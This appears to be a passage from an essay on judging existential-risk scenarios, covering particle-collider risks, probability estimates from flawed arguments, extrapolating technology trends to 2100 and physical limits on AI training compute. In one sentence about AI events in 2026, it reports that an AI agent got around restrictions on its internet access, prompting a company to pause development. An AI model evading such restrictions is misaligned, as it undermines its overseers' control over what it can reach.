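Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, reportedly said in an interview published in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent finds no way to derive such a number from the 1946 report. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe had written in the 1970s that ignition was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities.

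Bostrom still counts atmospheric ignition as a real risk in 1942, because people who did not know whether it was possible had to act on their best estimate. The physics condition also depends on what is known at the time, so ignition met it in 1942 but does not meet it today.

### Three accelerator disasters

The problem arose again at the end of the 1990s, when critics worried about particle accelerators, first the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven and later the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. These machines collide particles at almost the speed of light, concentrating a great deal of energy in a tiny space. Kent observes that the feared disasters generally rely on hypothetical phenomena that are not supported by evidence but do not, at first sight, contradict known laws.

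The strangelet scenario starts from the fact that ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, called up and down. "Strange matter" would also contain a third kind. Kent lists five things that must be true for it to destroy the Earth:

1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Small, negatively charged lumps of it, called strangelets, can persist.
3. The collider can produce them.
4. A strangelet can survive the collisions that slow it down in surrounding matter.
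5. It then fuses with nuclei and grows in a runaway reaction until it has consumed the planet.

Kent says that physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing, but that the other two would be plausible if those three were true.

In the black hole scenario, a collision in a particle accelerator creates a microscopic black hole that sinks into the Earth and swallows it. Most physicists expected any such hole to evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation. But two theorists had proposed using accelerators to test the theory of Hawking radiation. Ord and colleagues report that critics then asked whether a safety argument could assume the theory was correct.

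Vacuum decay would be worse than either. The vacuum of our universe may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If a collision tipped a small region into a lower state, a bubble of "true vacuum" would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The black hole scenario fits the physics condition least well, because it requires a widely accepted theory to be wrong. The other two depend on unproven hypotheses, but no established law clearly forbids them. All three meet the trend condition, since the colliders exist. Bostrom goes further and says that all of these outcomes seem impossible on the best current theories, but he adds that physicists do the experiments precisely because they don't know what will happen.

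### The argument from cosmic rays

Physicists can test these scenarios without first settling the theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly strike the atmosphere, the Moon and the stars, often with much more energy than any accelerator can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet, the Moon would probably not have survived for 4.5 billion years. Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument against vacuum decay in 1983.

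The cosmic-ray argument has the same weakness that Sandberg found in the 1940 article, because a collider may create conditions that differ from the natural ones. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, it throws debris forward at high speed, and a fast strangelet might not react with anything. But a head-on collision between two beams can produce a much slower strangelet.

In 1999 Dar, De Rújula and Heinz tried to close this gap by considering cosmic rays colliding in open space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets produced this way, and newly forming stars would absorb them. Dangerous strangelets would then destroy the stars, so the observed rate of supernovae limits how often this can happen. The three physicists concluded that the chance of a rapid catastrophe during RHIC's planned ten years was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. Busza and colleagues reviewed the same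 scenarios and derived their own limits from the survival of the Moon.

Kent objected that these limits were not low enough to show that the experiment was safe. He multiplied each one by a world population of six billion to find how many deaths it allowed on average. The table gives the results for the limits he discusses, including the revised limits from Busza's team.

| Evidence and assumptions | Upper limit on the chance of catastrophe in ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
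|---|---|---|
| Moon's survival, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Supernova rate, rapid destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Supernova rate, slow destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon's survival, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

Kent thought no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He argued that, by the usual principles of risk analysis, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. To be consistent with British rules on radioactive waste, the limit on the risk of killing everyone would have to be far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

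Kent also found plain errors. Dar's team had claimed RHIC could run safely for 500 million years, but over that time their own upper limit on the probability of catastrophe rises to 1, so it excludes nothing. Busza's team had described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew that description after Kent's criticism and said the theoretical arguments were sufficient by themselves.

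In a 2015 note, Kent adds that the Moon's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Busza's team set its limits at the level of risk where the Moon would have met, on average, one dangerous strangelet in its lifetime. At that level, the Moon would have had an e⁻¹, or about 37%, chance of meeting none, so its survival would be no surprise. A limit with 95% confidence would be about three times as high.

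Kent's criticism applies to the claim that the astronomical evidence was reassuring enough without current theory. None of this shows that RHIC was dangerous. Kent stresses that an upper limit on the risk is not an estimate of it, and that the true risk is exactly zero if that theory is correct.

### Correcting for survival

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) found a different flaw in arguments from survival. People can only observe a past in which their own planet survived. Even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of the universe every 10,000 years, everyone alive would be in a region that happened to escape, and would see a long, safe history. The Earth's survival therefore can't show that such disasters are rare.

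Researchers could test most scenarios by looking at objects whose destruction would not have killed us. We know that no other planet has turned into a black hole or strange matter, because astronomers would still detect its mass through its effect on the remaining orbits. This test doesn't work for vacuum decay, because its bubble would travel at the speed of light, so nobody could see one coming or observe the places it had already destroyed.

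Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters were frequent, few regions would survive that long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. Suppose that disasters strike at random, on average once every τ years. The chance that a region survives for a time t is then e^(−t/τ). If f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form at time t, the formation dates that observers find for their own planets follow the distribution

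f*(t) ∝ f(t) e^(−t/τ)

If τ is small, a formation date as late as the Earth's is very unlikely. Tegmark and Bostrom took f(t) from simulations of planet formation and calculated that τ exceeds 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence and 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence. Such a disaster therefore strikes a given planet at most about once in a billion years.

To apply this to accelerators, they relied on the Brookhaven review's suggestion that nature would trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator. Dividing one in a billion by 1,000 gives an upper limit of 10⁻¹² a year. With Kent's population figure, that allows up to 0.06 expected deaths over ten years, which is much lower than 120 but still about 1,000 times higher than the figure Kent derived from the radiation rules.

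The result holds only if the model of planet formation is roughly right and natural collisions are equivalent to those in the machine. Tegmark and Bostrom thought that uncertainties in the model would change the limit only by a modest factor. The equivalence is harder to check. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that something other than energy concentration might matter, and that an experiment might combine the relevant factors in a new way.

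### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues make a more general criticism. A scientific report that gives the probability of a catastrophe really gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs, and A that the argument is sound. The probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A report normally supplies only P(X|A), the first factor. Suppose that it puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring if it were. Then

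P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The result is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change it.

Scientists may make serious mistakes more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Physics may do better, but the strangelet argument from supernovae needs around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw about survivors after RHIC had already been running for five years.

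Such errors also occur when the stakes are high and the physics is well understood. In 1954 the designers of the American nuclear test Castle Bravo predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They knew the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

When a report puts a risk at one in a billion, correcting for doubt about its argument will nearly always raise the estimate, because the true probability can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. For ordinary risks, Ord and colleagues accept the objection that such doubt could just as well mean the risk is lower than reported.

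The factor P(X|not A) is a more serious difficulty because nobody knows how to estimate it. If it were one in a million in the worked example, the total would be only two in a billion. Even if the safety argument is flawed, a strangelet catastrophe would still require the first three items on Kent's list to be true. That is a reason to choose a low value, though a weaker one if the flaw is in the theory that makes those items look unlikely. The formula shows that the reported figure is unreliable, but it can't be used to calculate a reliable one without a sound estimate of this factor.

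Several independent arguments can reduce the problem. If a second argument also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the two are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example, the contribution from flaws then falls from one in a million to one in a billion. But arguments are rarely fully independent. Kent notes that the astronomical limits on strangelets also rely on theoretical assumptions, so one mistake could undermine both kinds of argument.

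In a 2008 safety review of black holes at the LHC, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments, each meant to hold if the earlier ones failed. They first argued that, according to several different physical theories, such a black hole would evaporate rapidly. If it did not, it would be dangerous only if it could quickly lose its electric charge, and current physics suggests that it could not. If both arguments were wrong, the outcome would depend on how gravity behaves at very small distances. Either the black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or it would grow so fast that black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

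Ord and colleagues thought this combination much stronger than any of its parts, but they still wanted a group with expertise beyond theoretical physics to estimate how likely the review was to be flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, speaking in Oxford, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the overall probability could be that low only if the probability of catastrophe given a flaw were below about 10⁻³⁷.

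### How far to loosen the condition

The physics condition misses any danger that depends on undiscovered physics. Admitting every scenario with some small probability of being true, whatever present physics suggests, would include such dangers, but it would also include Sandberg's example of someone who summons an army of demons and ends the world.

A sceptic should not give the scenario a probability of exactly zero, because then no evidence could change her mind, not even seeing the army. So she gives it a tiny probability. But many people believe in demons and might know something she doesn't, so she should move slightly towards their view. If she moves 1% of the way, her probability rises to about 1%, which is far too high to ignore when the outcome is the end of the world. The same reasoning applies to the next conspiracy theory, and there could be enough strange small risks to take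 up any amount of work.

Ord and colleagues face a similar objection, that their formula would forbid dropping a pencil because nobody can prove it harmless. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out. This suggests a narrower way to loosen the condition. A scenario that relies on unproven physics could deserve analysis if it rests on a definite hypothesis about the cause and implies something scientists could look for. Unlike the demons, strangelets meet this standard because they should also destroy moons and stars.

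Sandberg also suggests reasoning backwards from a way the world could end to what would have to happen first, then ruling out whole groups of scenarios at once. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit does this for natural disasters because it does not depend on the mechanism. If their model is right, even an undiscovered process that permanently sterilises planets at random has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of reaching the Earth before 2100. They warn that the limit does not generally cover disasters that only technology makes possible.

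Bostrom's list of possible causes of extinction includes "something unforeseen" to cover the remaining dangers. That entry has no stated mechanism, so nobody can check it against physical law, and any list of scenarios that pass the criterion will omit it.

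## Continuation of current technological trends to 2100

The trend condition depends on what "continuation" means, and the word has at least three meanings. It can mean constant growth, where a measured quantity, such as the price of solar panels, keeps changing at its present rate. It can mean continued invention, where invention goes on at its past pace and yields new kinds of technology. Or it can mean non-intervention, where nobody bans, slows or redirects a technology.

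### What each meaning admits

If continuing a trend means constant growth, scenarios that need more of something people already make count as realistic. For example, if laboratory equipment keeps getting cheaper, more groups will be able to alter a virus, and an engineered pandemic will become easier to cause without any new breakthrough. Drexler's self-replicating machines do not qualify under this definition, because nobody has built one and there is no record of price or performance to extend.

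Scenarios that require machines with no forerunner might pass the test if "continuing trends" includes continued invention. But there is no agreed unit for measuring the pace of invention. Based on past experience, we can expect some new kinds of technology by 2100, but we can't tell which ones. If this is the only meaning used, almost any machine that physics allows could pass.

Non-intervention matters most when the trend itself does the damage. For example, the warming estimates that Bostrom quoted assumed no mitigation, and climate scientists now dispute how useful scenarios with very high emissions are. Non-intervention is also hard to define neutrally, because people often keep a trend going on purpose. According to *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on DNA sequencing, chip makers planned their research around Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip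 doubles about every two years. The trend probably lasted partly because chip makers worked to meet it.

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) draws a related distinction between status quo trajectories, in which civilisation stays broadly recognisable and its underlying trends don't change radically, and technological transformations, in which breakthroughs put civilisation on a fundamentally different course. Its candidates for such breakthroughs are atomically precise manufacturing, biotechnology and AI.

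The status quo can mean a constant state, a constant trend or a constant change in the trend. The world's population, for example, is growing, but ever more slowly. If the trend stayed constant, the population would keep growing at today's rate, and if the change in the trend stayed constant, growth would keep slowing. Baum and colleagues cite United Nations projections with a 95% range of roughly 9.5 to 13.5 billion people in 2100, and they would count any outcome in that range as status quo.

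The boundary between continuing current trends and departing from them is blurred. Ordinary economic and technological change, compounded over decades, can produce a world very unlike the present. Some forecasts of transformative AI extrapolate Moore's law, and some forecasts of catastrophe extrapolate environmental damage. The criterion can therefore require only that technology develops continuously until the disaster, not that the outcome looks familiar.

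### Exponential and logistic growth

Constant growth is exponential. A quantity that starts at N₀ and grows at a constant rate r reaches, after a time t,

N(t) = N₀ e^(rt)

It doubles every (ln 2)/r years and never stops. A logistic curve starts in almost the same way but levels off at a ceiling L:

N(t) = L / (1 + (L/N₀ − 1) e^(−rt))

On this curve the growth rate at any moment is r(1 − N/L). When the quantity reaches 1% of its ceiling, the growth rate is only 1% below r, a difference far too small to see in real data. In the data used in *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), yearly changes in the price of solar panels scatter by about 15% around their trend. Yet the ceiling may be close, because going from 1% to half of it takes only 6.6 of the original doubling times, or about 13 years for something that initially doubles every two years.

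A trend that stays exponential for decades is often a series of S-shaped curves. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Moore's law in this way, with each innovation growing, levelling off and giving way to another. Such a trend continues only if new innovations keep arriving, and a good fit to past data does not guarantee that they will.

Rising costs can also end a trend. The same paper mentions Rock's law, under which the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. At that rate, the cost would grow by a factor of about 370,000 between 2026 and 2100. A factory that costs $20 billion today would cost more than $7 quadrillion, which is dozens of times the world's present annual output.

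The choice of curve can decide the result of an argument about catastrophe. In the unfinished draft *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) consider 100 groups that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. At that rate, the total probability takes about 3,000 years to reach 95%. They then let the number of groups grow exponentially, because the equipment keeps getting cheaper.

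If the 100 groups doubled every two years, the 3,000-year wait would shrink to about 20 years, when there would be about 100,000 groups. If growth were logistic and levelled off at 1,000 groups, the wait would be about 300 years. After the first two years, the exponential curve gives 200 groups and the logistic curve 182, a difference too small to detect in a rough count of secretive laboratories. Shovelain and Turchin also point out that a smaller catastrophe could end the trend by halting technological development before a larger one became possible.

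### How well extrapolation has worked

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested extrapolation on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources, computer hardware and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data up to a past year and comparing it with what happened next.

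They compared six proposed laws of progress. The two that matter most here are a general form of Moore's law, in which cost C falls with time t, and Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft and makes cost fall with cumulative production x:

Moore: C = C₀ e^(−mt)

Wright: C = B x^(−w)

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to x^(-w), where x is cumulative production. If x grows as e^(gt), cost falls exponentially at the rate wg, which is the same form as Moore's law.

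The two laws make different predictions when production departs from exponential growth. If a government restricted the production of some technology, Wright's law would predict that its cost would fall more slowly, while Moore's law would predict that it would keep falling at the same rate. The database had too few technologies with such departures to show which law is right, so it is unclear how much a trend depends on people's decisions to keep producing.

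Errors grew with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues used data ending in 2009 to forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The typical error rose from a factor of two after 11 years to about five after 21.

Farmer and Lafond used a similar set of data but a different model, a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

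y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock. Shocks don't fade in this model, so a bad year raises the expected cost in every later year. If the forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the mean squared error, measured in units of the yearly variance, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the second bracket comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The second comes from misjudging the average rate of change, an error whose effect grows the further ahead the forecast goes. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data, and beyond that point the misjudged rate matters more. A 75-year forecast would therefore need 75 years of data just for the two terms to be equal. Of the 66 technologies that Farmer and Lafond started with, only American milk production had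 a record that long.

The formula was tested on 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each made from only six years of data. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but they were larger than predicted because years of unusually fast or slow progress tend to cluster. Adding a term for this clustering made the model fit the data. At horizons beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that progress had been slightly slower than forecast.

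The test probably overstates how well extrapolation works. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the 66 technologies because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The dropped technologies included crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They used the whole record to decide, but a forecaster in the past couldn't have known which technologies would keep improving.

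Farmer and Lafond's full formula, with the clustering term, shows what happens over longer periods. The table gives its results for solar panels, using 33 yearly price changes up to 2013. Only the first two rows are within the range they tested.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 times cheaper | from 1.6 times dearer to 12 times cheaper |
| 20 | 7 times cheaper | from 1.4 times dearer to 74 times cheaper |
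| 40 | 55 times cheaper | from 1.2 to 2,600 times cheaper |
| 75 | 1,800 times cheaper | from 3 to 1.1 million times cheaper |

The direction of the trend is still fairly clear after 75 years, but its size is almost unknown. Even the range in the last row, which is based on a typical error of a factor of about 25, may be too narrow. If errors instead kept growing as they did in Nagy and colleagues' solar forecast, the typical error after 75 years would be a factor of roughly a million. The two models give similar errors at 20 years, and too few long records exist to show which is better beyond that.

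These results suggest that an analyst can apply the trend condition by stating how much better or cheaper a technology must become for the scenario to work, then comparing that figure with the range. A scenario that needs solar panels to become twice as cheap by 2088 passes easily, and one that needs them to become a billion times cheaper fails. Between those figures, extrapolation often can't settle whether a scenario passes.

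### Forecasts of new technologies

Cost records exist only for technologies already in production, so to judge forecasts of new ones, researchers have to look at earlier predictions. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) examined predictions by several authors in the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and judged their accuracy "respectably high".

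*Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* reports that expert assessors gave the forecasts an average accuracy of 0.76 and found that 89% of the forecasts named directions of research that had materialised or still looked promising. The second figure is generous because it includes technologies that still hadn't arrived after 20 years. The paper also reports that forecasts about information technologies were significantly more accurate than forecasts about physical ones. Many catastrophe scenarios need a physical device, so the average may overstate the accuracy of forecasts about them.

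Applying the trend condition means judging both whether a technology will exist and whether it will exist by 2100. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. An analyst who extrapolates a curve to get a date should therefore also ask specialists whether the technology is likely to work at all. The study also found that forecasters were as likely to expect a technology too late as too early.

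Muehlhauser (2019) was less encouraged by the historical record. In *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, published by Open Philanthropy, he looked for evaluations of forecasts of ten years or more. He found it hard to learn much from them because forecasters often wrote too vaguely to be scored and rarely said how confident they were. He also notes that people who think long-range forecasting works tend to cite a few old successes, while people who doubt it cite a few bad failures.

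Even the favourable evidence covers 20 to 30 years, which is less than half the time left until 2100.

### The choice of a base period

A forecaster who extends a trend must choose where it starts. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a system can complete half of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR found that this task length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023 and about every 196 days since 2019.

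All three figures come from the same series. Over two years, the fastest rate would multiply task length by about 290, the middle one by 48 and the slowest by 13. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months, close to the middle figure. But by May, METR considered its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, so its tests can no longer track the trend closely.

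The choice of start date hardly matters when extrapolating to 2100, because every choice gives an absurd result. Even at the slowest rate, if a system could handle a five-hour task in January 2026, its successors in 2100 could handle tasks of about 10⁴² hours, whereas the universe is only about 10¹⁴ hours old.

### When a trend meets a physical limit

Continuing trends and known physics can conflict, because a trend that continues long enough may require something that physics forbids. The computation that companies use to train AI systems is a clear example. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the largest training run with a published estimate in 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and that the computation used in such runs was growing by a factor of about five each year.

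In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases one bit of information. At temperature T this minimum is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 K, or 27°C, it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts, which adds up to 5.5 × 10²⁴ joules a year. A year of sunlight could therefore power about 1.9 × 10⁴⁵ erasures. If each operation erases one bit, the time until a single training run needs all of it is

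t = ln(1.9 × 10⁴⁵ / 5 × 10²⁶) / ln 5 ≈ 26.6 years

Growth at the present rate would reach the ceiling around 2052. If it continued to 2100, it would exceed the ceiling by a factor of more than 10³³.

Large changes to the assumptions do not move this date much. Ordinary arithmetic erases many bits in each operation, and if it erased 1,000, the limit would arrive about four years earlier. If people could use only 1% of the sunlight, it would arrive three years earlier. Capturing the sun's entire output would delay it only until about 2065. The growth rate matters more, since runs that only doubled each year would not reach the limit until 2087.

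The calculation also favors the trend by assuming that chips operate at Landauer's minimum, when today's AI chips use hundreds of millions of times more energy per operation. If chips became no more efficient, the growth would reach the limit around 2040, and the cost of electricity would presumably stop it well before then.

Reversible computing might get around the limit. Landauer's minimum applies to erasing information, so a computer that kept enough information to run every step backwards could in principle use less energy. But such a machine would still have to erase information to correct errors and clear its memory for reuse. To keep the trend going after 2052, engineers would also have to cut the number of erasures per operation fivefold every year for almost half a century.

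The trend condition must therefore mean that a trend continues until it reaches a limit. The limit may be physical, as here, or economic, as with chip factories. Baum and colleagues list growth up to a fixed ceiling as one possible long-term trajectory, and expect it for any civilisation confined to the Earth, where matter and sunlight are finite.

A ceiling can make the distant future easier to judge than the near future. By 2040, growth of five times a year would give 28 times as much computation as growth of four times a year. By 2100 the difference would no longer matter, because both would have reached the ceiling decades earlier. But the trend may stop far below the ceiling.

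### Why 2100?

None of this evidence is specific to the year 2100. Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts only up to 20 years ahead and called even that cut-off somewhat arbitrary. They also cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less. Before 2100, a technology could improve faster or slower than its current trend.

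The year 2100 is a practical end date because population and climate projections commonly run to it, which makes them easier to combine with a forecast about technology. Many children born in 2026 will still be alive then, so the period also covers dangers to people who already exist. These are reasons to care about the period up to 2100, but they don't show that anyone can foresee its technology.

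Baum and colleagues object to short horizons in general. They compare researchers who study only the coming decades to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. By that argument, 2100 is too early, since the most important changes may come later. That objection is fair, but so is the opposite one, that the forecasting record suggests 2100 is too late.

A moving horizon, such as 75 years from the date of assessment, would at least stop the period from shrinking every year. Another option is to report the decade in which the central forecast expects a technology to become available, along with the range, so that readers could apply their own cutoff date. Convenience is the most defensible reason for the criterion to keep 2100.

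### The charge of technological determinism

*Democratising Risk*, a critique by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, objects that much of the study of existential risk assumes technological determinism, the view that technology develops almost by itself, whatever people decide. Its examples include Bostrom's technological completion conjecture and the theory that military and economic competition will almost certainly lead someone to build any technology that offers a strong strategic advantage. Other researchers merely doubt that trying to control technology is a good use of effort. Cremer and Kemp argue that all three positions lead researchers to stop considering bans and moratoriums.

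They offer historical evidence that technological development isn't automatic. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies. The 1976 ENMOD treaty then banned the hostile use of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research. People used glass and steam engines for ceremonies for centuries before putting them to practical use. In the early industrial revolution, coal-fired steam engines replaced more reliable and efficient water mills because factory owners could build the engines in cities, where there were many poor people to hire.

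Bostrom had rejected strong determinism in *The Future of Humanity*, well before this criticism. He wrote that technological capability largely sets the ground rules of human life, but that this is consistent with the Industrial Revolution happening at another time or not at all. He also accepted that development might have branching points that lead to quite different technologies. His conjecture is about the capabilities people eventually acquire, not which of two machines they use first, so the example of the steam engine and the water mill doesn't refute it.

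A second reply is that the trend condition concerns only what would become possible *if* trends continued. Someone can accept that a scenario would become possible and still work to stop the trends, just as a doctor who says that a patient will die without treatment isn't claiming that treatment is useless. This reply works for the criterion on its weak reading, but it doesn't answer Cremer and Kemp's complaint about how researchers behave. They say that influential texts move from "this will come unless someone stops it" to "nobody can stop it", a separate claim that needs its own evidence, and then recommend developing protective technologies first.

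The competition argument is the strongest support for that second claim, and ENMOD only partly answers it. Governments give up a weapon more easily when it offers little advantage, and *Democratising Risk* doesn't show that control of the weather would have been decisive in war. The history of nuclear weapons is better evidence for Cremer and Kemp's position. These weapons clearly offer a strategic advantage, yet most of the states that could have started a nuclear programme never built a weapon.

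Events in AI during 2026 gave some support to both sides. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, and in September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to coordinate the pace of development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. So the trend depends on choices. But Semafor had reported in February that Anthropic was dropping its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, which suggests the kind of pressure that the competition argument describes.

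An analyst applying the trend condition must therefore decide which restrictions count as part of the present trend. A treaty that has held for fifty years belongs in the baseline, and an analyst whose scenario requires its collapse should state that assumption. One company's voluntary pause is much weaker evidence about 2100, because the company may soon resume and its competitors may carry on in the meantime.

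## Which catastrophe scenarios pass and which fail

The table applies the weak reading of the criterion to nine scenarios that often appear in writing about threats to humanity. A pass means only that the scenario deserves closer analysis.

| Scenario | Physics condition | Trend condition | Weak point of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Passes | Passes, because the weapons exist | Scientists disagree about how severe the worst effects would be |
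| Engineered pandemic | Passes | Passes as a global catastrophe | The steps that lead to extinction are extrapolation |
| Loss of control over advanced AI | Passes | Passes provisionally | The later steps rest on short trends |
| Self-replicating nanotechnology | Passes | Undecided | Nobody has built such a machine, so there is no trend to extend |
| Asteroid impact or supervolcano | Passes | Passes, because it needs no technology | The pass carries no information |
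| Stagnation or collapse | Passes | Passes only if the condition is an upper limit on technology | Nobody could tell by 2100 whether the loss was permanent |
| Hostile aliens | Passes, if they travel slower than light | Fails if taken literally | Human trends are no guide to alien technology |
| Shutdown of a simulated world | Passes only the weakest version | Does not apply | No known observation could test it |
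| Supernatural destruction | Fails | Passes, because it needs no technology | The verdict assumes that all causes are physical |

### Nuclear war

Nuclear war doesn't depend on technological trends continuing, because the weapons already exist. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, reports about 12,500 warheads, nine-tenths of them American or Russian.

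The number of warheads has been falling from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s. If it kept falling at the same average rate, only a few hundred would remain in 2100. But a war could start in any year before then, and governments know how to rebuild their arsenals. According to the review, they have also failed to renew important arms treaties.

In the worst nuclear war scenarios, most deaths would come from hunger, because smoke from burning cities would enter the upper atmosphere, dim the sun for years and ruin harvests. The review cites one estimate that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. Another team expects less soot to form and spread, and therefore milder effects. The two teams disagree about how much smoke the fires would produce and where it would go, not about the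 laws of physics.

The likelihood of such a war is just as uncertain. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) found estimates for this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%. Whether the scenario passes the test does not depend on any of these figures.

### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

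Asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions pass trivially, because they have happened before without any technology. They would also have passed in 1700 or 10,000 BC, so the trend condition doesn't help in judging them.

Past events are a better guide. According to Willis and colleagues, an object about 3 km wide, large enough to devastate the whole world, hits the Earth about once in 10 million years. A supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years. At those rates, the chance of at least one by 2100 is about one in 135,000 for such an impact and one in 200 for a supereruption.

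A supereruption would not necessarily threaten the survival of our species. The Cambridge review reports that volcanologists doubt any single eruption could cause extinction. It also reports that newer evidence makes it unlikely that the eruption of Toba, 74,000 years ago, almost wiped out humanity, as some scientists once thought.

Technology still affects how dangerous these events are. The long survival of the human genus suggests that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 a year, according to a study cited in the review. But the researcher Seth Baum cautions that this figure leaves out the weaknesses of modern civilisation, which early humans did not share. Technology can also help defend against these events. Astronomers have mapped the paths of 95% of asteroids wider than 1 km, and the chance of one that size hitting the Earth in the coming century is about one in 120,000.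 Willis and colleagues found experimental ways to deflect an asteroid but no credible way to prevent a supereruption.

An analyst could therefore use trends to judge whether a defence will arrive in time, even though they are irrelevant to whether the disaster can happen. Asteroids are still included in current lists of catastrophic risks, and the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risk Report 2026* lists them as its fifth risk.

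### Engineered pandemics

Several parts of this scenario have already happened, though never together. Influenza killed between 1 and 5% of the world's population in 1918. The Cambridge review also cites an estimate that diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas. Leading states have run large biological weapons programmes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to kill everyone except its few thousand members. It tried to make an anthrax weapon, but the attacks it managed to carry out were local and used nerve agents.

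The rest of the scenario is extrapolation. It assumes that falling costs and skill requirements will eventually let a small group cause a global catastrophe, and that somebody could make an organism more dangerous than any in nature.

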